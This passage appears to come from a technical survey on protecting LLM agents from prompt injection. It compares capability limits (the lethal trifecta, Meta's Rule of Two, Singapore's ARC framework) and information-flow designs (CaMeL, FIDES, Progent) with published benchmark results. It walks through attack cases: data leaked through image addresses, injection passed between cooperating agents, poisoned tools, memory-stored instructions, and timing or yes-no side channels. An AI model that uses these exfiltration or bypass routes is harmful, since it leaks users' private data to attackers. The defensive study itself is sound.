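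The order of events needs separate tests, because the table shows only which conditions are present. An attack may succeed if the attacker becomes a contact before sending the instruction, but fail if this happens afterwards.

Combinatorial testing depends on its list of conditions, just as a coverage score depends on its list of categories. A tester at Microsoft could have covered every pair of senders, wordings and links and still missed EchoLeak, unless the list also included a Teams service that fetches outside addresses.

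## Limiting what an agent can do in combination

A tester who had never heard of the Teams service could still have asked why Copilot needed to load outside images while it had company files and a stranger's email in its input. The tester would be starting from what the agent can do instead of from a list of attacks. An agent with no way to send data out can't leak a file, whatever the email says.

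Writers use the word "capability" for three different things:

- An *attacker capability* is something an attacker can read, write, query or change, such as the text of an incoming email.
- A *system capability* is something an agent can reach or do, such as search private files or send messages.
- A *capability token* is an unforgeable permission, attached to data or to a program, that allows specified uses only. Some systems use these tokens to enforce rules about where data may go.

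The logo email needed an attacker who could write to the owner's mailbox and a system that could search private files and display images. Removing any one of these three capabilities would have stopped it.

### What an attacker controls

NIST sorts its taxonomy by the attacker's goal, but it also records what an attacker must control to mount each attack. For predictive AI it lists six capabilities:

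| Attacker capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training samples | Data poisoning |
| Label control | Choose the labels on those samples | Ordinary poisoning ("clean-label" poisoning works without it) |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm or its libraries | Backdoors |
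| Testing data control | Alter what the model receives in use | Evasion, backdoors |
| Query access | Submit inputs and see the results | Evasion, slowing the system down, many privacy attacks |

A single capability can serve several classes of attack. An attacker who can only query a model may be able to cause a wrong result, use up computing power, or work out whether someone's record was in the training data. Other attacks can need two capabilities. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later includes it in an input to the trained model, so a defender who blocks either step stops the attack.

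NIST's taxonomy of attacks on generative AI lists four attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, query access and *resource control* (control of the documents, web pages or other outside material that a model reads). An attacker with resource control can use indirect prompt injection to pursue any of the taxonomy's four goals, which are disrupting a service, corrupting its output, stealing information and enabling misuse.

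A stranger who emails the example assistant's owner has only resource control, which is enough to send the logo email, the price list with the false account number, or a set of decoy puzzles that increase the bill. The plan with one control per class lists these attacks in different rows, but keeping strangers' text away from the assistant, in both the mailbox and saved files, would stop all three.

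Defenders partly decide what attackers control. NIST points out that a company that publishes a model's weights gives everyone model control. Attackers can also gain capabilities during an attack. Someone who copies a model by querying it can study the copy to design stronger attacks on the original.

This way of describing attackers shows what to expect from each one, but not how much harm would follow, because that depends on what the agent can do once someone has misled it.

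### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule about system capabilities comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

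This kind of theft requires all three conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. Willison counts both loading an image and showing a link for the user to click as external communication.

Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers showed such a theft in a real product, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the product. In effect, they were removing one of the three abilities, the ability to send data out, one route at a time.

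### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
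- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. A new session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to check them.

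Property C makes this rule broader than the trifecta. Suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and can search and delete private files, but can't send anything out. Nobody can steal the files through it, so it doesn't have the trifecta. It still breaks the Rule of Two, and a stranger's email could make it delete the files. In *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025), Willison welcomed the broader scope because the trifecta covers only data theft.

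Meta writes that the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically", so the reduction shouldn't depend on how the model responds to a given email. That holds only if ordinary software enforces the limits. If the limit is just an instruction telling the model not to load images, an attacker can try to override it. Meta supports the rule with reasoning and hypothetical agents, not with an experiment.

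### Which ability the example assistant should lose

The example assistant has all three abilities under either rule, although none of its tools is called "send". It reads strangers' mail, searches private files, and makes outside requests whenever it displays an image. Its developer could remove any of the three:

| Ability removed | How | What the owner loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
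| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only mail and files written by approved people | Help with mail from anyone new | An approved person forwards a stranger's text |
| Private data | Each email gets its own session, without files or other mail | Any answer that needs the contract or earlier messages | A misleading summary |
| External communication | The application blocks outside images and clickable links | Pictures in newsletters and the convenience of links | The assistant repeats the false account number |

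Blocking images and links probably restricts the owner least. The assistant can still use both the emails and the contract to answer "What does Hartmann want from me?" The other two options are awkward because the mailbox contains private data and also receives text from strangers. Meta's hypothetical email assistant has the same difficulty. Meta suggests removing its access to private data by running it in a test environment, for example, but that would be little help to someone who needs to answer real email.

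The developer might prefer to allow images only from a short list of addresses, but an agent can still leak data through its choice of address, as in the ZombieAgent exercise. With one address for each digit, the agent could send an eight-digit contract number in eight requests. The hypothetical travel agent in Meta's example may visit only addresses from trusted sources, which is stricter because the attacker can't supply the set of addresses.

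Meta also allows an agent to change its abilities partway through a session. It can start with web access, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The example assistant could load a newsletter's pictures while the newsletter is its only input, then stop loading images for the rest of the session once it opens a private file. If it could turn images back on after reading the contract, the next image request could leak the contract number.

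### Singapore's framework for agents

The trifecta and the Rule of Two each concern one combination. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has made a broader attempt with its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the framework, which attaches risks and controls to what an agent can do. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, Singapore's national framework for agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls.

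Khoo and colleagues start from abilities because tools are too numerous and change too quickly. Many different products search the web, while a single GitHub tool can both read and change code. They list 13 capabilities in three groups:

- **Cognitive:** planning, delegating to other agents, and choosing tools
- **Interaction:** conversation, images and sound, official communication, business transactions, web access, computer use, and other connections to software
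- **Operational:** running code, managing files and data, and managing systems

ARC also covers an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and the design of the whole system. Each risk must arise from one of these elements and lead to a named kind of harm. The cause must be a failure of the agent, manipulation by an outsider or a fault in a tool, so the framework includes mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. The controls have three levels: some are compulsory, some are standard but adaptable, and some are for high-risk systems.

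In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has three capabilities. These capabilities, together with the agent's components and design, give 38 possible risks. The team scores each risk for impact and likelihood and keeps the 10 that pass its threshold, which lead to 17 controls. A second team assesses a coding agent with seven capabilities and keeps 25 of 48 possible risks. Its threshold is lower, which accounts for part of the difference, so the counts don't measure how much riskier the coding agent is.

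The latest version listed in *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (LatticeFlow, 2025) dates from December 2025 and has 46 risks and 108 controls. (The worked examples use a draft list with different numbering, so the counts don't match.) Its two controls for tool poisoning, a technique for which ATLAS had none, are testing new tools in isolation and using only tools from trusted developers. The early versions of the false Postmark tool would probably have passed the isolated test because they did nothing wrong. A check on the developer would have had a better chance of catching the tool.

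### What happens when ARC treats abilities one at a time

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies an earlier version of ARC to a fact-checker made up of six agents. One agent searches the web and another searches an internal collection of documents. ARC treats any one agent's abilities as abilities of the whole system, which is the right way to start.

The developers then assess 35 risks separately. They score prompt injection through web pages 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. They score exposure of sensitive data from files 1 for each, because such file collections usually contain public information. No entry covers a web page that makes the system look something up in its files and put it into its next web search. This hardly matters with public documents. But if another team copied the design for personnel files, its system would have the lethal trifecta, and the team could still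 fill in the table without considering file access and web search together.

Khoo and colleagues know about this problem and mention risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities as a common kind of "residual risk", the risk that remains after the team has applied its controls. GovTech provides no standard template for assessing it. The three residual risks in the fact-checker example are sophisticated injections, errors that spread through several steps, and unreliable sources.

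So a framework that starts from abilities can still leave out combinations, as a list of attacks does. ARC's main controls for injection through web pages are also familiar. They filter input, remove special characters, and use structured search services instead of raw pages. These controls make an injection less likely, but the agent keeps every ability that an injection could misuse.

### Two abilities can be enough to do harm

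Meta's diagram of the Rule of Two marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe". Willison soon disagreed. In a discussion of *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), posting under a username, Willison pointed out that this pair can cause harm without any private data. Every pair leaves something:

| Abilities the agent keeps | Harm that is still possible |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content and private data | The assistant tells its owner to pay a stranger's account |
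| Untrusted content and outside action | A stranger's email makes an agent send spam |
| Private data and outside action | An agent misunderstands its owner and deletes the wrong files |

Meta answers that the rule is meant to address only the worst consequences of prompt injection. It explicitly leaves out agents' mistakes, spam, excessive privileges and misinformation in answers, and Meta tells developers to keep applying least privilege. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't justify a developer relying on it alone. Willison considered adding an exception for the second pair in the table but concluded that it would spoil the rule's simplicity, which is much of its appeal.

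### Abilities add up across sessions, tools and agents

The Rule of Two applies within a session, but agents keep notes between sessions. On Monday the example assistant reads a stranger's email, with no access to private files, and saves a note that summaries should show a certain logo. On Tuesday it has access to private files and can load images. It reads no outside mail that day, but it does read its own note. Each session has only two of the three properties, but the attack still works. The OpenClaw exercise used a similar route when text from a web page ended up in a settings file.

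A fresh context window doesn't help here, because it clears the model's input but leaves the notes in place. The developer could treat every note from a session with untrusted text as untrusted too, but the application would have to record where each note came from.

Users also combine abilities themselves. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to connect tools from different sources, and Willison warns that no vendor can protect a user who combines all three parts of the trifecta this way. Sometimes a single tool has all three. GitHub's official tool, for example, could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish changes.

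Cooperating agents raise the same problem, which Spera (2026) formalises in *Safety is Non-Compositional* using sets of abilities and rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gains that". The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules until they add nothing new. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F, the set of forbidden outcomes.

Spera's central theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is not. The proof needs only three items and one rule:

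- u₁: read a private file
- u₂: send a request to an outside address
- f: private text reaches an outsider (forbidden)
- the rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f

An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but together they can, because the rule requires both abilities. If every rule needed just one ability, the closure of a union would equal the union of the closures, and combining safe agents would always be safe.

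The trifecta needs three abilities, so a company can approve each of its agents separately, test every pair and still miss the danger. Suppose one agent reads strangers' mail, another searches private files and a third loads outside images. No one or two of these agents could carry out this theft, but all three together could.

The lesson is much the same as in McCullough's work on connected components, and Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The theorem doesn't show how often joint systems fail. It also assumes that the agents pool their abilities, so it doesn't apply to agents that never exchange anything.

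Spera's remedy is to find the smallest unsafe sets in advance and check whether a group's combined abilities contain one. Data theft under Willison's rule has only one such set, so the check is easy, but in general there can be a huge number to find. Spera also classes checking a single candidate as computationally hard. This looks like a mistake, because the check requires computing one closure for the whole set and one more with each member removed. The result is only as good as the rules someone has written down. If nobody knows that a Teams service fetches outside addresses, the calculation will wrongly classify Copilot as safe.

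### Misjudged tools and useful agents

Developers can easily misjudge what a tool can do, as the Teams service in EchoLeak showed. Willison calls the ways a tool might send data out "almost limitless". Meta proposes that tools declare which of the three properties they have, so that software can allow an action, block it or ask for approval. This would help when a tool's authors understand it and declare its properties honestly.

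Declarations would not have helped with the Postmark tool. An agent that used the tool to send its owner's mail, but read nothing from strangers, had only properties B and C, so it complied with the Rule of Two. Human approval might also have failed, because the tool added the blind copy itself and the owner would have approved an ordinary message.

Another objection is that people want agents for jobs that need all three abilities. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses don't fit the rule, such as a background process with nobody there to approve its actions. Meta also warns that a person who is there may confirm a request without reading it. An owner who has to approve dozens of image addresses a day will not check each one for a contract number.

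The alternative is to rely on the model or a filter to recognise attacks, and adaptive attackers have beaten most such defences in tests. Willison concludes from this that the Rule of Two is the best practical advice currently available. The example assistant would lose less than the general objection suggests, since it can do most of its work without loading a stranger's images. An agent that has to use confidential prices to negotiate with strangers by email would lose much more.

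### How many agents break these rules

The share of deployed agents that have all three abilities is hard to estimate. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, says that agents in businesses often have them, but this is a vendor's impression, not a count. Willison's 17 cases show that the combination has been common in well-known products, but not how many products avoided it.

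Spera reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier tool results together. Most such steps are harmless, like comparing prices only after finding both flights and hotels, so the figure isn't a rate of rule-breaking or incidents.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that none of the descriptions named the lethal trifecta as covered or excluded. They argue that a company should remove one of the trifecta's three abilities before looking to insurance, because the risk depends more on how the company sets up its agent than on chance.

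A survey would take fairly little effort, because an auditor can read an agent's permissions without attacking it. The result would be a lower bound, since data can also leave in ways the permissions don't show.

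## Tracking where data came from and what it may be used for

An agent that uses confidential prices to negotiate with strangers by email needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A finer control would let the agent keep all three but stop particular data from reaching particular people. To do this, the software around the model has to record where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

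The newest tests suggest that tracking data this way can stop nearly all planted instructions, but sometimes leaves agents able to complete far fewer ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and found that it cut the attack success rate from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) used different tasks and attacks in *Beyond Instruction Override*. CaMeL held attack success to 1.3 per cent, but agents completed only 13.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent without a defence.

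### The confused deputy

CaMeL borrows from an old idea in computer security, the capability token. In the 1960s, when many people's programs began to share one computer, researchers proposed giving each running program a list of capabilities. Each capability identified one object, such as a block of stored data, and specified its permitted uses, for example reading but not writing. A program could do nothing to an object missing from its list.

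*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident that showed why such tokens were necessary. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code, which recorded statistics in a system folder. The company therefore let the compiler write to any file in that folder, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

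The compiler had the right to change the billing file, but the user didn't. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources and couldn't separate them. With capability tokens, the user would have had to supply a token for the output file, not just its name. The compiler would have used its own token only for the statistics.

Hardy also considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names, but someone would then have had to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. The rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

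The example assistant is a confused deputy when it handles the logo email, because it follows a stranger's instructions using its owner's right to read the contract. Access tokens issued only to the assistant wouldn't solve this, because it would still need permission both to open the contract and to load images.

Information-flow control tracks data by attaching labels that stay with it as a program copies, combines or summarises it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define when a program is free of confused-deputy attacks and relate this definition to integrity in information-flow control.

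### How CaMeL handles the logo email

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", also builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- The *planning model* receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the untrusted text.
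- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no tools.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

Suppose the owner of the example assistant asks for a summary of the newest email, checked against the current contract, and the newest email is the logo email. The planning model writes its program before the email is opened, so nothing in the email can add a step such as "forward the inbox".

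| Step | Sources of the data | Permitted readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the newest email | Stranger | Owner, stranger | Stored without the planning model reading it |
| Find the current contract | Private files | Owner | Stored in the same way |
| Ask the quarantined model for a summary | Stranger, private files | Owner | The summary includes the image address with the contract number |
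| Display the summary | Stranger, private files | Owner | Allowed |
| Load the image | Stranger, private files | Owner | Refused |

The email's attack on the quarantined model succeeds completely. But the summary draws on both the email and the contract, so only people allowed to read both may read it. The stranger may read the email but not the contract, which leaves the owner as the only permitted reader. Loading the image would send part of the summary to the stranger's server.

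No part of the system has detected an attack. The policy could still allow pictures in an ordinary newsletter, because their addresses come from text the sender already knows.

This protection depends on the developer treating each image request as a separate tool call, which a developer could easily miss. The interpreter checks tool calls, but many applications load images automatically when they display an answer. If the example assistant did that, the interpreter would check only whether the owner may read the summary, and the contract number would leak through the image request.

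CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, which makes some rules about whole sequences hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. It maps the possible paths through the program and tests them against rules about the order of steps, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can repair its plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

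### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from influencing decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
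|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside data | Change what a call contains, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
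| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through named variables | Corrupt the text in a variable |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of action through the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse an email and calendar assistant much like the example assistant. They expect a fixed plan to make it only slightly less useful, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. But a fixed plan doesn't protect the content of those actions. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant add private information to the reply in invisible characters.

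CaMeL's labels are meant to close this gap by letting the interpreter refuse to send text derived from private files to anyone who isn't allowed to read those files. But if the owner wants to tell Hartmann one date from a confidential contract, the policy needs an exception, and the reply might contain more than the date.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, Microsoft's version of this approach. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It hides a tool's result from the planning model only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted. For example, the planning model might read an email's date but see only a variable name in place of its text.

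FIDES can also handle some tasks in which the next step depends on the hidden text. If the owner asks the assistant to book any meeting requested in today's mail, a quarantined model reads the emails and answers only "yes" or "no". One bit of information is too little to contain an instruction, so the policy can let the answer influence the next step.

The policies combine two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. It may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Costa and colleagues point out that the second rule doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, although it limits what an injection can leak.

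They prove that a planner with this kind of tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*, which rules out forbidden direct flows of data. They chose it over non-interference, a stricter property studied in the 1980s that would in effect stop an agent from taking publicly visible actions after reading anything secret.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to control tool calls rather than labelling the data. A rule might allow messages only to Alice. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

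A solver program compares each proposal with the current rules. If the new rules allow only tool calls that the current rules already allow, they take effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. An injection may cause the model to propose a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox, but the solver will identify the proposal as an expansion. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the agent's permissions cannot expand without approval.

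The designs differ mainly in what they track and what they take for granted:

| Design | What it tracks | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and every tool call meets the policy | An honest request, correct labels and a suitable policy |
| FIDES | Trust and permitted readers | No direct flow of data that the policy forbids | Correct labels, and trustworthy models and tool descriptions |
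| Progent | Permitted tools and arguments | Permissions grow only with approval | An honest request, tight initial rules and a careful approver |
| Design patterns | Mostly which model reads untrusted text | Limits on the actions that such text can trigger | A task that fits the chosen pattern |

### Newest results by model

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo injection benchmark for teams of agents. A coordinating agent received each request and passed parts of it to specialists. Every figure below comes from 949 attacks.

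| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

These results come from separating planning and reading alone, because CaMeL's policies were switched off. The benchmark's attacks have also become dated for newer models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the test can't measure what CaMeL would add. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed.

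On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better models seem to cope better with planning in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) supports this for agents that operate a computer. It found that planning everything beforehand was workable and that performance depended mostly on how well the planning model reasoned. This result may also mean that current benchmarks require less reaction to events than real work does.

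Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tested attacks that corrupt a permitted task without replacing it. In one case, a buyer asks for a refund on a damaged item. The authorised refund in the platform's records is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy to justify $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so the attack changes only the amount.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
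|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's filter, which removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

These are averages over five models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5). Progent barely helped because the agent used the expected tool and took the false amount from material it had to read. CaMeL's attack rate is probably low in part because the agent finishes so few tasks, which gives it fewer chances to do harm.

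The testers wrote CaMeL's policies themselves and required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. More flexible policies might have allowed more legitimate work but also more attacks. CaMeL's performance also depends on how developers describe its tools. The planning model writes its program without seeing any tool output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's output before their agents did reasonably well.

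*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports similar results for newly generated attacks. They succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, but agents with CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of their tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter, 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90 per cent of their tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor.

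These designs did worst in the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, where neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent measurably reduced attack success across five models. The finding applies only to versions that the researchers adapted for a command line. Those versions may have failed because a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so permission to use it restricts little unless the rules also cover the commands.

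### Earlier AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. Task completion is a simple average over AgentDojo's four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
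| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness through the way it hides text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points.

The zeros should be read with some caution. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attackers will plant instructions.

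Progent, also tested with GPT-4o, cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues also added Progent to existing agent software, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and got attack success rates of around 1 per cent. Progent therefore looks practical to install, although the tasks and attacks still came from AgentDojo.

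Progent did much better here than in Zhang and colleagues' test because the attacks were different. AgentDojo's attacks are designed to make an agent do an extra task, which often requires a tool or recipient that the user's request doesn't. Zhang and colleagues' attacks require no additional tool or recipient.

### When one protected agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all worked the same way. The clearest example has three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One reads a database of job applicants, one sends notifications, and a coordinator directs both. The user asks to have a summary of the applicants sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

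The database agent and the coordinator handle the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans don't change. The coordinator then sends the notification agent the message "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction in the summary and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

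Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a team has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool, including another agent. It doesn't show how common such requests are. McCullough's connected components had the same kind of problem.

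The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately. The coordinator would write "Send the provided content to the recipient" and attach the summary as a labelled variable that the next planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models, but agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

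### What the guarantees leave out

A false statement can do harm without any forbidden tool call. The example assistant could retrieve the price list with the false bank account and tell its owner the number, and the owner is allowed to read the answer. CaMeL would have recorded that the number came from a stranger, but this helps only if the application shows the source. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output and recommend combining Progent with other defences. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but say that developers can check them where the default isn't appropriate. An application that displays images automatically needs this extra check.

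Harm is harder to rule out when it comes from actions the agent is permitted to take. In the refund case, the agent had permission to issue refunds, and the attack required no other permission. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it, so that the refund amount could come only from the platform's records. Someone would have to decide which source has that authority for each value.

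Attackers may also learn secrets from the choice or order of an agent's tool calls, from timing, or from the size of network messages. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover these leaks. If an outsider can tell from an agent's actions how it answered a series of hidden yes-or-no questions, 27 well-chosen questions are enough to reveal an eight-digit contract number (log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6). Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would block too much legitimate work.

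Labels and policies can be wrong. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although one of them may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues suggest software could mark a document as trusted after an injection filter checks it, but they acknowledge that relying on filters can weaken the guarantee. The interpreter can also have weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the interpreter's Python with a language built for security, because some Python features make it hard to prove where information can go.

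Progent's guarantee also depends on the person who approves new permissions. In the main AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore offered no protection, and the low attack rate came from the rules the language model wrote. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval, so careful review is more realistic than it would be if users had to approve every action. Shi and colleagues concede that they can reduce the harm from users' mistakes but not eliminate it.

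These designs offer less protection against a poisoned model. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, and Shi and colleagues assume that attackers can't change it. A planning model trained to misbehave when a request contains a certain phrase could write a harmful program without reading any untrusted text. CaMeL's policies would still apply to that program, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that these policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. The example assistant's interpreter would still block the program from sending the contract to a stranger, but it might let the program delete it, since the owner has the right to do that.

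## Attack lists and capability limits compared on the same threats

A poisoned planning model could delete the contract but not send it to a stranger. Limiting the agent's abilities also stops only some of the harm from other threats. The table below shows which harm the limit stops and which it leaves for eight threats, and what an attack list would prompt a defender to do about each.

An attack list here means a taxonomy of attacks with recommended defences, such as OWASP's list or ATLAS. A capability limit is any restriction, enforced by ordinary software, on what an agent can reach or do, or on where its data may go. The letters show the kind of evidence behind each entry: M for a measurement, whether or not the defence did well; C for a recorded incident or demonstration; and A for an argument.

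| Threat | What an attack list prompts | What a capability limit prevents | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email leaks private data | Filter the text and contain a fooled model (M) | Data leaving by any route the software checks (M) | A route nobody has noticed (C) |
| Jailbreak for harmful text | Safety training and filters (M) | Nothing in the answer itself (A) | A task split between accounts or models (M) |
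| Poisoned training data | Check the data and its suppliers (A) | Forbidden actions by the poisoned model (A) | Wrong answers after a secret trigger (A) |
| Poisoned tool | Review tools and their updates (C) | Access beyond what the tool's job needs (A) | Misuse of the access it does need (C) |
| Resource exhaustion | Limit requests and work per task (M) | Use above the budget (A) | Waste below the budget (A) |
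| False answer triggers a wrong action | Check answers against sources and filter planted text (M) | Actions based on values from an unauthorised source (M) | A person who acts on the false answer (A) |
| Model oversteps its task with no attacker | Narrow its permissions, if the list has a suitable category (A) | Actions outside an isolated environment (C) | Harm through access the task needs (C) |
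| Instruction stored in memory for later | Protect and check the memory (A) | Later actions, if the note keeps its "untrusted" label (A) | A note that only slants later answers (A) |

About half the entries are supported only by argument. Only two of the entries for capability limits are supported by measurements, both from tests in which an attacker planted text for an agent to read.

### Reasons for the entries

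For the injected email, a defender following OWASP's list would turn to filters and, since 2026, to designs that assume someone will fool the model. Adaptive attackers have beaten most filters in tests. CaMeL stopped nearly all planted instructions on an older benchmark. Neither approach helps with a route that nobody has noticed, such as the Teams service in EchoLeak.

Attack lists are more useful against jailbreaks. The harm is in the text itself, so restricting files or messages doesn't prevent it, though restricting who may use the model can. Safety training has a measurable effect. Most of the agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused nearly all harmful tasks when given them whole, but completed many of the same tasks when they were split into parts.

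An attack list leads defenders to check training data before a model is trained, whereas a capability limit restricts what the finished model can do. If the checks miss a few planted samples, the model may still give a harmful answer when a prompt contains the trigger phrase. A capability limit does not prevent this, because the model needs no special permission to answer.

The false Postmark tool shows the limits of both approaches to poisoned tools. A review would have caught it only if reviewers also checked updates. A capability limit could have kept the tool away from private files, but any mail tool has to see messages and contact a mail server, and the false tool needed only that access.

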